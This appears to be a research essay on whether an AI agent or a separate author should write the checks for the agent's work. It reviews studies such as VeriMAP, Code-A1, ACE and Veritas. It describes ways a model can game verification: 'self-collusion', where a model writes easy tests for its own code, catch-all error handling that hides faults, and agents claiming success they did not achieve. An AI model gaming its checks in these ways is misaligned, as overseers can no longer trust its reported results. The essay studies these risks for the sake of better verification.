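| Stack blocks, with disguised names | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97% |

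The program did better in every column, but the last two don't fit the usual worry that a planner will be too lenient when checking its own work. On graph coloring and the disguised blocks, GPT-4 was far too strict, rejecting nearly every right answer, including its own. The rules of each puzzle were also fixed, so no one had to decide what success meant. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 was a poor evaluator, but it provides little evidence about who should write the conditions.

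Kambhampati and colleagues proposed that a language model help draft the rules that the critics apply, with human experts correcting and approving them once for each kind of problem. They therefore did not insist on a separate author for the critics. In a travel-planning trial, a language model listed the types of critic required, with light human supervision, and wrote working code for several of them. A program external to the planner applied these checks, which a model had partly written. The design adds a person who approves the rules and has no part in the repeated attempts that follow.

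Planning by language models has since improved greatly. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 360 new tasks, some of which needed plans of several hundred steps. GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all meaningful names. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% without special planning aids on an older and easier set of tests, which includes the disguised blocks that GPT-4 almost always failed.

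The claim that language models cannot plan is out of date, but the case for an external verifier is stronger. Corrêa and colleagues still ran every plan through VAL, the validation program that Kambhampati's group used, and discarded those that failed. Even the best model produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. VAL can check these plans because each task comes with a formal statement of its actions and goal. A shopping request has no such statement, so somebody has to write one, and a better planner might well write a better one.

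### What a separate author may not know

The strongest reason to let the planner write the checks is that it has the context. That context may include the fact that the shop sells the requested kettle only in pairs, or that the next step needs the order number in a certain format. An author with only the user's request would lack these facts and could reject a good result or accept an unusable one. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, checks from a GPT-4.1 planner led to better results than a generic verifier on all five sets of tasks.

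In Feather and Smith's work, Feather built the checker without being an expert on the planner, and early versions reported whole batches of problems in plans that were fine. A typical cause was a wrong guess about a default value. Real faults were so rare that Feather learned to treat a large number of alarms as a sign that he had misunderstood something, and he asked the planner's experts about the problems he couldn't explain. Their help made the checker usable, but any such explanation can also pass the planner's mistakes on to the checker.

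In the 100-run example, the second author's advantage disappears if missing context reduces the slips their check catches from nine to two. The check would then accept 80 right runs, 3 misread ones and 8 slips, for a total of 91, the same as the planner's check. This is most likely to happen with checks on single steps, because someone who has not seen the plan may not know that a cart panel should appear at some step. They can still say what the cart should contain at the end, since that follows from the request.

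The two kinds of check can be combined. If a run must pass both the planner's check and the poorly informed second author's check, at most 3 misread runs and 1 slip get through, and at least 95% of accepted runs are again right. However, either check can now reject a good run. The combination also doesn't help when both authors misread a request because it was ambiguous. For example, only the user knows which kettle "the kettle we had before" refers to, so any number of models could misread it.

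## Experiments in which the system that acts writes its own checks

In October 2025, Tianyang Xu and colleagues released VeriMAP, a system whose planner writes the checks along with the plan. Their paper, *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, is one of the few that measure both how much these checks help and how often they accept a wrong result.

### A strong planner and a cheap executor

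The planner is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each subtask, it writes an instruction, names the inputs and outputs, and adds the checks. It also records which subtasks need the output of others. Some checks are a few lines of Python that raise an error if a condition is false. Others are plain-language criteria, such as that a summary must mention the criminal charges.

The executor, the smaller GPT-4o mini, receives the planner's instruction and the relevant earlier outputs, but never the original task. A program runs the Python checks, GPT-4o mini judges the plain-language ones, and the subtask passes only if every check passes. After a failure, the executor receives the error message or an explanation and tries again, with up to three attempts by default. If all three fail, the planner receives information about what went wrong and writes a new plan with new checks. The system starts over with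 that plan and stops after at most five rounds.

One competition problem asks whether some number x is never a solution of this equation, whatever the value of a:

```
(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0
```

The executor solved the equation for a, got a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and answered with both numbers. The planner's check substituted each number into the original equation. At x = 2 the left side is 16 for every a, so 2 is never a solution. At x = −2 the left side is 0 for every a, so −2 is always a solution. The answer failed the check, and on the next attempt the executor correctly answered 2. In a comparison system without such a check, the verifier accepted both numbers because it, too, looked only at the denominator.

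Here the planner interpreted the problem correctly and the executor made the error. If GPT-4.1 had misinterpreted the question, the executor could not have detected it, because it never receives the original wording.

Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a similar system whose generic verifier, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each output followed the subtask's instruction. They also tested the system with no verifier, and GPT-4.1 working alone with the same tools.

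| Tasks | No verifier | Generic verifier | Planner's checks | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several news articles (MultiHopRAG) | 67.00% | 77.60% | 78.20% | 68.40% |
| Short Python functions (HumanEval) | 78.88% | 88.96% | 93.92% | 90.24% |
| Harder programming tasks (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 28.38% | 28.38% | 40.54% | 36.49% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 57.20% | 87.00% | 93.60% | 91.80% |
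| Competition math (Olympiads) | 21.40% | 29.00% | 41.20% | 40.80% |

The planner's checks beat the generic verifier by about 12 percentage points on both the harder programming tasks (30 of 74 against 21) and competition math. Both models are now old, and some of these tasks would be easy for current ones, so the comparison between columns matters more than the scores.

In VeriMAP, unlike in the baseline, a stronger model wrote the criteria, a program evaluated many of them, and the executor had to return its outputs in a fixed format. More importantly, the experiment never tested checks written by a user or by a second copy of GPT-4.1 that had not seen the plan. The results show that explicit checks from a strong planner are better than a vague judgment from a weak verifier, but they don't show whether a separate author would have done better or worse than the planner.

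When Xu and colleagues ran both systems in a single pass, with no retries or new plans after a failed check, VeriMAP still led by 8.4 points on competition math, about two-thirds of its full lead. They suggest that having to write checks also improves the plan. On the harder programming tasks, the lead was only 2.7 points in a single pass but grew to 12.2 when failed checks could lead to retries or new plans. The generic verifier rarely triggered another try on these tasks, so its system averaged 1.07 plans per task, while VeriMAP averaged 1.85.

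The kind of check also seems to matter. With OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP still beat the generic verifier on four of the five sets, but it lost on the news questions, by 10 points with o3 and 14 with Claude. GPT-4.1 had written most of its checks for those four sets in Python, but most of its checks for the news questions were in plain language, and GPT-4o mini had to judge them. Much of the benefit may therefore come from checks that a program can evaluate.

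### Wrong answers that passed the planner's checks

The study also reports how often wrong results passed and right results failed, but it does not define these percentages. They could be shares of all tasks or, like the false acceptance rate defined earlier, shares of the wrong results only.

The reported false-acceptance percentages must be shares of all tasks, not of wrong programs, as the results on the harder programming tasks show. The baseline got 53 of 74 tasks wrong, which is 71.62%, and its reported false-acceptance rate is also 71.62%. No whole number out of 53 gives that percentage; the closest, 38, gives 71.70%. The generic verifier therefore accepted all 53 wrong programs.

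On HumanEval, the baseline's false acceptances are 13.51%, although only 11.04% of its answers were wrong. The numbers probably come from different subsets of the benchmark's 164 tasks, since 13.51% is 20 of 148 and VeriMAP's 2.14% is 3 of 140, so the table below leaves HumanEval out.

| Tasks and checks | Wrong in full runs | Wrong in a single pass | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
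| Competition math, planner's checks | 58.8% | 68.0% | 55.4% | 1.0% |
| Competition math, generic verifier | 71.0% | 76.4% | 65.4% | 1.4% |
| School math, planner's checks | 6.4% | 10.8% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| School math, generic verifier | 13.0% | 18.0% | 12.8% | 1.8% |
| Harder programming, planner's checks | 59.5% | 68.9% | 23.0% | 21.6% |
| Harder programming, generic verifier | 71.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 0.0% |

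Most of VeriMAP's wrong answers in math had passed the planner's checks, whether the last two columns describe full runs or single passes. The study does not state which it counted. If it counted full runs, the shares would be 94% in competition math and 100% in school math. If it counted single passes, they would be 81% and 59%. The programming row is hard to reconcile with full runs, because VeriMAP would have ended with a rejected program on 43 of 74 tasks after trying five plans on each, yet it averaged fewer than two plans per task.

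Retries would produce such a pattern even with good checks. Say an executor is right half the time, and a check accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. If the executor tries again until an answer passes, it ends up right 83% of the time (0.5 out of 0.6). All the remaining wrong answers have passed the check, even though it rejects 80% of wrong answers, because the executor replaces every answer that fails.

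Passing the checks is still weak evidence that the final answer is right. On the full-run reading, VeriMAP accepted right answers to 40.2% of the competition problems and wrong answers to 55.4%, so an accepted answer was right 42% of the time, compared with 41% for all its answers. The benefit of the checks came almost entirely from the retries they triggered.

VeriMAP also scored nearly the same on these problems as GPT-4.1 did alone. This would be expected if the planner's checks caught the executor's mistakes but missed the planner's own. But VeriMAP can outperform its planner. With o3 as planner, it solved 68.4% of the problems, while o3 alone solved 58.6%.

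The checks were also sometimes too strict, rejecting a correct program in 16 of the 74 harder programming tasks. VeriMAP ran about 14 Python checks and 2 plain-language checks per task, and a single failure is enough to reject a result. If each of 16 checks independently rejected just 2% of correct programs, about 28% of correct programs would fail at least one.

Replanning adds another risk because the planner replaces the checks along with the failed plan, so a requirement that the executor could not meet may disappear. Xu and colleagues do not report whether the later checks were weaker.

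*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested web agents built on small models on 104 live-website tasks, with a language model judging whether each subgoal's post-condition held. After one round of replanning, the agents completed more of their subgoals and more of the tasks. But when they wrote their plans in a formal planning language, the share of human-written steps with no counterpart in the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5% after replanning. This could mean that the planner narrowed the goal, though some of those steps may have been finished already, since an agent could continue from its last successful subgoal. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that exploring the site led to more workable plans, and the higher task success supports this. A developer could still guard against a narrower goal by keeping the check for the whole task unchanged while the planner revises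 the steps.

### Tests that coding agents write as they work

VeriMAP's planner has to write checks, and the system acts on failures. Coding agents can often choose whether to write tests for their own changes, and can ignore the results. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs by six models that were among the strongest in late 2025. The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, where hidden tests decide whether a fix works. In 3,000 of the runs, the prompt briefly recommended testing edge cases and left other decisions about testing to the model.

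| Model | Runs with a new test file | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and came close to the best score, while the three weakest models wrote test files in nearly every run. The models differ in many other ways, and weaker ones may need more help, so this doesn't mean that testing hurts.

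Much of what the agents wrote in these files printed values instead of checking them. Excluding GPT-5.2, which wrote too few files to compare, the files contained 44,196 statements that printed a value from the running program and only 8,796 assertions. A print statement shows the agent what the program did, and the agent then decides whether that looks right. This can reveal a problem the agent did not think to test for, but the agent doesn't write down its standard of success, so nobody else can inspect that standard or rerun the check.

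Between 51% and 60% of each model's assertions required one exact value, while between 4% and 9% accepted a range or an approximate value or checked for an expected error. Requiring an exact value makes a test strict, but if the agent has misread the problem, a correct fix will fail the test.

The agents also tended to write their tests after starting work. In runs that solved the problem, the first test file appeared on average 41% of the way through and the last at 78%. By then the agent probably had a diagnosis in mind, and often a fix.

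A user could not have picked out the successful runs by counting test failures. Commands that ran the agents' tests ended in an error about 20% of the time in successful runs and 21% in unsuccessful ones. This is a crude measure, since an error could come from a missing package, and a good test may be meant to fail until the agent has fixed the bug.

Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four models and ran each on all 500 problems again. They told two to write at least one new test file and told the other two not to write any.

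| Model | New instruction | Runs that switched as asked | Change in problems solved | 95% interval | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 0 | −14 to +14 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | −5 | −17 to +7 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | −13 | −32 to +6 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | −9 | −29 to +11 | −32.9% |

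None of the changes in problems solved was statistically significant. The change in the number of tokens used, the pieces of text that a model processes, was much clearer. Without new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking needed about half as many input tokens.

The tests may still have been of some use. Both models that stopped writing them solved slightly fewer problems, and the intervals allow for a loss of about 30. Agents that wrote no new files could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code directly. GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it solved 27 problems it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs, but Chen and colleagues ran each instruction only once per problem, so they could not separate that variation from the instruction's effect. Some of the original runs also used a different version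 of the agent software.

The experiment also left tests optional, so agents could finish without passing their own tests. But much of VeriMAP's advantage on the harder programming tasks appeared only when failures had consequences.

### When passing its own checks earns a model a reward

The experiments so far mostly used models without further training. The worry about incentives is that training a planner on passed checks will teach it to write easy ones. Xu and colleagues tried such training on a small scale. They fine-tuned the GPT-4.1 planner on pairs of plans, teaching it to prefer plans that had led to a successful, verified result over plans that had failed verification. They started with 150 pairs and added others in which GPT-4.1 had deliberately put mistakes in the worse plan.

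Accuracy rose from 41.20% to 44.85% in competition math, but fell from 78.20% to 64.77% on the news questions and slightly on the other three sets. The news questions were the tasks with checks mostly in plain language, the kind that is perhaps easiest to make vague. But Xu and colleagues do not report how the checks changed, and the drop could be a side effect of training on so few examples.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, call the more general danger "self-collusion". It can arise when a model writes both programs and tests during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The model is rewarded when its programs pass tests and when its tests expose faults. If it can see its program while it writes the tests, it can choose tests that the program will pass. This raises its total reward, because it gains more from the passing program than it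 loses from the weak tests.

Wang and colleagues' own reward formulas show how this could happen. Let P be the share of the tests that the program passes. For a problem with no stored tests from earlier rounds, the rewards are:

```
program's reward = P
tests' reward    = 0.5 × (share of tests that are valid) + 0.5 × (1 − P)
```

If all the tests are valid, the two rewards add up to 1 + 0.5P, so a model that received the sum would do best when P is 1. It would get 1.4 if its program passed four of five tests and 1.5 if the tests were so easy that it passed them all. This argument depends on adding the two rewards. If training compared each set of tests only with other sets and rewarded the programs separately, a passing program would add nothing to the reward for the tests, and the incentive to write easy tests would be much weaker.

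Earlier systems avoided the problem by hiding the program from the model when it wrote the tests. Those tests tend to be generic, because the model can't target weaknesses in a program it hasn't seen. Wang and colleagues instead train two copies of one model, a coder that receives only the program's reward and a tester that receives only the tests' reward. The tester can then safely read the program, and it is rewarded for breaking it.

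For each of 9,688 programming problems, the coder wrote eight programs. The tester read each program and wrote eight sets of five tests for it. Each test had an input and an expected output. Before using the tests, the system ran their inputs through a reference solution, discarded the unusable ones and corrected any wrong expected outputs. It also kept a "Mistake Book" of tests the coder had failed, so that the coder would not forget how to handle them.

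The table gives average accuracy on three programming benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes, measured in billions of parameters. Wang and colleagues compared their method with training on the fixed tests that came with the problems, and with a single model that wrote both the programs and the tests but couldn't see the programs when it wrote the tests.

| Model size | Before training | Fixed tests | One model, program hidden | Two models, program visible |
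|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3 billion | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7 billion | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

Using two models gave the best results at every size, but the lead over the single model was at most 1.5 points, and only 0.3 for the largest size. Wang and colleagues describe the fixed tests as human-annotated, but the problems come from KodCode, which its creators call a synthetic dataset. The results with the fixed tests are therefore doubtful evidence about checks written by people.

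None of these results measures self-collusion directly. That would require rewarding a single model for writing both programs and tests, letting it see its programs, and checking whether its tests became easier. The single model in this comparison never saw its programs when it wrote tests, and its tests were not noticeably trivial. When each model could make five attempts, the single model's tests had higher mutation scores than the separate tester's at all three model sizes (55.6% against 53.1% for the largest), but more of the separate tester's tests were correct.

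Two more experiments with the smallest model give less direct evidence. In one, Wang and colleagues rewarded the separate tester only for writing valid tests, not for finding faults, and it wrote trivial tests even though it was a different model from the coder. So a separate author can still write weak checks if it is not rewarded for finding faults.

In the other, they kept both models but hid the program from the tester. The coder's average fell from 56.95% to 55.00%, below the 55.88% that the single model reached under the same restriction. Using separate models to write the code and the tests thus showed a benefit only when the tester could also see the program and earned a reward for breaking it. A difference of about one point on one small model could be chance, and the two training methods differ in other details, but this is the closest the study comes to isolating the effect of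 having a separate model write the tests.

One example shows how seeing the program can help the tester. The task was to find all the different sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program could return the same set twice, a fault that both the fixed tests and the untrained tester's tests missed. After training, the tester tried the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of zero, which exposed the repetition.

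This qualifies the advice to hide the attempt from whoever writes the check. A writer who gains when the work passes can use the attempt to choose easy conditions, but one who gains from finding faults can use it to choose hard ones. Code-A1's tester couldn't decide what counted as a fault, however, because the right answers came from the reference solution. Without that solution, the tester could have earned a reward by demanding wrong outputs. A shopping agent has no such reference for a new request.

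### Test inputs without expected outputs

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) uses one model for both roles but gives it much less control over the standard. As solver, the model writes programs. As adversary, it writes difficult inputs without stating the correct outputs. The system runs each program on each input and records only whether the program finishes normally, crashes, runs out of time or uses too much memory.

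For each problem, the model writes 16 programs as the solver and 16 test inputs as the adversary. Training encourages inputs that some programs pass and others fail, and discourages inputs that every program passes. The two roles share an underlying model but have separate sets of adjustable parameters on top of it. Training therefore does little to push the adversary toward helping the solver.

Leaving out the expected output also removes one source of shared errors, because the model can't write its own wrong answer into the test.

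Finishing normally is a very weak condition, because a program that always prints zero will meet it on every input. For the shopping agent, the equivalent would be a check that the browser showed no error message, which would pass even with the wrong item in the cart. Huang, Yu and Wei therefore still rely on an outside standard, the correct outputs supplied with the training problems, although ACE needs no reference programs. A program can enter the training data only if it passes at least 80% of the tests that use those outputs and finishes normally on at least 30% of the adversary's inputs.

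After five rounds of training, a four-billion-parameter model solved 46.7% of problems from CodeContests, a set of competition tasks, on the first try, up from 41.7%. A seven-billion-parameter model improved from 23.2% to 29.3%. Both also improved on two other benchmarks.

Huang, Yu and Wei also replaced the trained adversary with an untrained generator of varied tests, and accuracy on CodeContests was about four points lower. This suggests that the adversary's goal mattered, not just the variety of its tests. The comparison needs some caution because it puts the full system at 34.8%, below both the 46.7% in the main results and the model's score before training. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

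A solver can also learn to avoid crashing without becoming correct. Huang, Yu and Wei warn that it might wrap its code in error handling that catches every error and lets the program continue, which would hide a fault from any check that only detects crashes. The ordinary tests would catch many such programs, but only if the hidden fault affects an output they cover.

ACE can also miss mistakes that all the programs share. If all 16 programs fail on an input, the system discards it, on the assumption that the input is probably invalid. *CoSPlay* (2026), which describes a method for improving programs and tests together while a model works on a problem, points out that a test no program passes may be valid and expose a common bug. ACE has no correct output for the new input, so it can't distinguish an invalid input from a shared bug.

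## Experiments with checks written from the task alone

A model that writes a check before anyone attempts the task cannot tailor the check to the attempt. The model can still misread the task, leave out a requirement or demand something the user never asked for. *Veritas*, from November 2026, presents a tool that writes checks this way, and measures how often those checks are wrong.

### How Veritas writes a check

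For each task, a language model writes a check, a small program that reads the evidence from an attempt and returns pass or fail. The model works through OpenCode, a coding agent that lets it read files and run commands. It receives the task and the starting state of the environment, but no reference solution, official tests or attempt. On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the task description also includes a note on what the task tests, so the model has somewhat more information than a customer's request would give.

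The coding agent cannot test its check as it would normally test a program, because it has no attempts at the task to run the check on. It may also see things in the environment that will not be available when the check runs. The task text may omit requirements too. A refund request does not mention that the company's staff must confirm the refund with the customer first. *Veritas* adds three things to the plain coding agent to deal with these problems.

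A notice at the top of the instructions lists the evidence the check will receive. On τ²-bench, the check receives the conversation, including the agent's tool calls, and the database before and after the attempt. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it receives only the state of the files afterwards. The model must skip any requirement that can't be checked from this evidence, and must not invent a substitute. If a requirement can be checked from both the database and the conversation, the check must use the database, because an agent can write that it has canceled a booking without canceling it.

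The model can also search a library of 19,603 rules about finance, law, banking and airline operations, and use those that fit the task. Most come from a collection of expert grading criteria, and the 77 airline rules come from other tasks in τ²-bench. The library is available only when the evidence includes a record of what the agent did and said, so the model can't use it for the command-line tasks.

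Finally, the instructions contain nine principles, which amount to the following:

1. Work out the expected result from the task, not from a remembered solution.
2. Judge observable results, not details of the method.
3. Fail an attempt that did nothing, made a mistake, stopped partway or faked success.
4. Pass a correct attempt even if its wording, order or format is unexpected.
5. Never write a check that always passes or always fails.
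6. Do not use the network or look for official answers.
7. Cope with missing or malformed data, and always deliver a file.
8. Use the weakest comparison that still separates right from wrong.
9. Before finishing, confirm that the file is in the right place, loads and contains the required function.

The eighth principle is that a check should not require an exact value unless the task does. For the $40 kettle, a check for "at most $40" would fit this principle better than one for "exactly $40".

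After the model writes a check, a program tests it. If the check crashes or accepts an obviously wrong outcome, such as the untouched starting state, the model is given the problem and rewrites the check once. The new version replaces the old one only if it does well on the same test. On τ²-bench, the test only confirms that the file loads, so a check that accepts the starting state can get through.

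### Agreement beyond chance

*Veritas* compares its tool with seven plain coding agents, which got the same trial and second chance. All used GLM-5.2 and wrote their checks from the task alone. The researchers treated the benchmarks' official verdicts as correct, after removing tasks and attempts on which they found the official checks unreliable.

The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two judges for the agreement expected by chance:

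```
κ  = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)
pe = pV × pL + (1 − pV) × (1 − pL)
```

Here *po* is the share of attempts on which the new and official checks agree, *pV* is the share the new check passes, and *pL* is the share the official check passes. The share *pe* is how often the two checks would agree if they passed attempts at rates *pV* and *pL* but independently of each other.

Suppose 20 of 100 attempts are right. A check that rejects everything agrees with the official verdict 80% of the time, but its kappa is 0. A check that accepts 15 of the right attempts and 5 of the wrong ones agrees 90% of the time. Chance alone would give 68% agreement, so its kappa is about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement.

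The results below count a missing verdict as wrong, so a tool that often fails to produce a working check can score below zero.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Weakest plain tool | Best plain tool | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 166 | 0.164 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| Bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 435 | 0.396 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 189 | −0.043 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
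| Scientific computing (TB-Science) | 219 | −0.201 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

The plain tools' scores differ strikingly, even though the same model wrote all the checks. Part of the difference comes from how often the checks gave a verdict at all. On Terminal-Bench, a tool called pi agreed best with the official verdicts when its checks gave one, with a kappa of 0.671. But 67 of the 189 attempts got no verdict, which lowered its score to 0.048. Veritas left only 7 without a verdict.

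Veritas's lead is modest. On τ²-bench it scored 0.061 higher than Claude Code, the best plain tool on that benchmark, but the scores of two identical Claude Code runs differed by 0.083. The researchers refined their instructions on tasks from τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified. They added the other two benchmarks after settling the design, so Veritas's leads of 0.078 and 0.074 on those are better evidence. The advantage depends on the model. With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat the model maker's own coding agent on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's Codex CLI beat Veritas on the three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

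*Veritas* removes its three additions to OpenCode one at a time. On τ²-bench, kappa fell from 0.787 to 0.726 without the notice about evidence, to 0.472 without the rule library and to 0.250 without the nine principles. Plain OpenCode, with none of the three, scored 0.563. Giving the model more information without the principles made its checks much worse than plain OpenCode's, because it wrote more conditions and rejected more correct attempts. These are single runs, but the drop to 0.250 is far larger than the differences between repeated runs.

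The principles mattered much less for bug fixes, where removing them lowered kappa by only 0.032. Removing the notice about evidence reduced kappa from 0.741 to 0.579 on that benchmark, mainly because the number of attempts without a verdict rose from 15 to 46.

### A date of birth and a free bag

In one banking task, a customer asks whether her spending qualifies for a rebate on her card's annual fee. The agent must verify her identity, using a call that creates a record in the database. The researchers took a correct run and deleted this call, but kept the conversation in which the customer gives her date of birth.

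Plain OpenCode's check accepted the damaged run because it looked for either a verification record or a conversation in which the agent asked for identity details and the customer supplied some. Veritas's check required the record and rejected the run. Both systems had the information that the database would be available, but only Veritas had the rule that the database takes precedence.

In the second case, an airline customer with silver membership books a basic-economy ticket and wants to use all her free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gives her one free bag, but the model writing the check cannot see the policy. Plain Claude Code searched the database, found that no basic-economy booking included a bag, and concluded that the allowance was zero, so its check rejected a correct booking with one bag.

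With the three additions, Claude Code found a rule from another task that gives silver members on economy tickets two free bags each. It reasoned that basic economy probably allowed one fewer, and its check accepted the booking. The guess was sensible and happened to be right, but the customer-service agent had the policy and did not have to guess. Claude Code, as the separate author of the check, therefore knew less about the policy than the agent it was judging.

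These examples show how the additions can help, but not how often. Across all the τ²-bench tasks, the additions lowered Claude Code's kappa from 0.726 to 0.688.

### Right work rejected

The generated checks in these experiments mostly erred by rejecting correct work, although the usual worry is that such checks will be too weak. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, and the plain tools' checks accepted between 30% and 42%. Veritas had so few missing verdicts that they explain little of its low acceptance rate. Its checks were much better at catching wrong outcomes. They rejected the untouched starting state in 97% of tasks, and they rejected 89% of the wrong outcomes that the researchers had made by cutting the reference solution short or damaging its files.

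Such a check can still be useful. If an agent is right half the time, and the check accepts 45% of right outcomes and 11% of wrong ones, about 80% of the outcomes that pass are right. But the check also rejects more than half of the agent's right work. An agent that tries again after each rejection could waste many attempts, or replace a right answer with a wrong one that passes.

Some checks reject correct solutions because they rely on a guessed answer. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must predict which positions in six protein sequences have an unnamed feature, and only the exact answer is right. The supplied data do not determine that answer. The model makers' own coding agents, running Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, guessed it and wrote checks that required an exact match, so both sets of checks rejected the reference solution. Veritas's checks tested the format and whether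 each predicted position held cysteine, an amino acid common to all the examples.

Veritas's checks agreed with the official verdict on all seven attempts at this task, but they are weak. They would accept any well-formed wrong prediction that listed only cysteines. The test could not reveal this weakness because every wrong attempt had a missing or damaged answer file. Following the eighth principle on this task removed a false rejection but made a false acceptance possible.

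Yin and colleagues found the same tendency in all 36 combinations of models, tools and settings they tested. The generated checks were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false rejections they analyzed came from checks that rejected every test case for their task. The models had added unjustified conditions, then either tested their checks only on solutions that met those conditions or never confirmed that the checks could accept anything. The checks they examined came mostly from GPT-6 Astra, so strong models have this problem too.

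Neither study compares these checks with ones written by the agent being judged, so neither shows that a planner would write weaker or stricter checks. The checks might be strict because a writer who has not done the task has to guess at details, or models might write strict checks regardless of what they have seen. VeriMAP's planner, which knew the plan, wrote some checks that were too weak and others that were too strict. A direct test would have one model write checks for the same tasks with and without seeing its own plan, then apply both sets to the same attempts.

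The attempts in *Veritas* may also make false acceptance look rarer than it is. Most are artificial, such as reference solutions, empty runs and runs with one damaged action or file, and a real agent's mistakes may be harder to notice. *Veritas* also ran nearly every configuration only once.

### Scoring criteria for web tasks

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues presented in April 2026, uses language models to write the criteria and apply them. A model reads the user's goal and lists separate criteria, each with a point value, before it sees what the agent did. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's text record alone and then with the screenshots, so that unsupported claims stand out.

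The system reports two results. One is a score for how well the agent worked:

```
process score = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply
```

The other is a yes-or-no judgment on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page can get full marks for the process and still fail on the outcome.

Rosset and colleagues have the model write criteria separately from scoring, to stop it from choosing lenient ones that suit the agent, but criteria written from the goal alone also had faults. One task was to find a live music event on one website and songs by its artists on another. An early version of the system deducted points for missing ticket information and links, which the user had not requested. The researchers now instruct the model to include only what the task requires.

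The researchers compared the system's outcome judgments with human ones on two sets of runs. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.64 on 140 runs labeled by their own annotators and 0.58 on 106 runs labeled by outside annotators. The outside annotators agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the system, with a kappa of 0.57 before they saw its judgments and 0.53 afterwards.

| Result of the Universal Verifier | Own annotators, 140 runs | Outside annotators, 106 runs |
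|---|---|---|
| Kappa with human outcome labels | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Failures it called successes | 1% | 8% |
| Successes it called failures | 32% | 31% |

The system therefore also erred toward rejection, though some of those rejections may have been right. After reading the system's reasoning, the outside annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had initially given credit to an agent that found a list of maps but never gave it to the user. But some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation.

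Two earlier systems that judge web agents without written criteria, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, did worse than Rosset and colleagues' system, even when all three used GPT-5.2. WebVoyager's judge had a kappa of 0.43 on the first set and 0.36 on the second, and WebJudge had 0.33 and 0.31. But those two systems also handle screenshots differently, and Rosset and colleagues give no figure for the effect of writing the criteria first. They estimate that better criteria accounted for about half of their improvement in kappa, which covers several changes at once.

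The outside annotators also saw the system's criteria, without scores, before making their first judgments. If the criteria omitted a requirement, the annotators may have overlooked it too. Their agreement with the model is therefore better evidence that it applied the criteria well than that it chose the right ones.

### Formal specifications that say too little

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, May 2026) gave models 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and had them write a complete specification from each problem's description. Each specification consists of a precondition on the input and a post-condition on the output, written in the language of Verus, a tool that proves programs correct. If the post-condition is too weak, Verus can certify a wrong program.

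The researchers tested each specification on hidden cases that included valid and invalid inputs and right and wrong outputs. Most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs came from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that contestants submit to break each other's programs. A specification succeeded only if it classified every case correctly. The table separates specifications whose only fault was being too weak from those that failed on at least one valid input or right output, including any that did not compile.

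| Model | Judged every case correctly | Only too weak | Failed on a valid input or right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 4.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 18.8% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 7.6% | 41.3% |

Three open-weight models succeeded on 21.5% to 25.5% of the problems. Agarwal and colleagues give enough detail to break down the last column for GPT-5.3-Codex. Of its 581 specifications, 54 did not compile, and about 82 compiled but failed on a valid input or correct output. About 109 had no fault other than being too weak, so weakness was the more common error among specifications that compiled.

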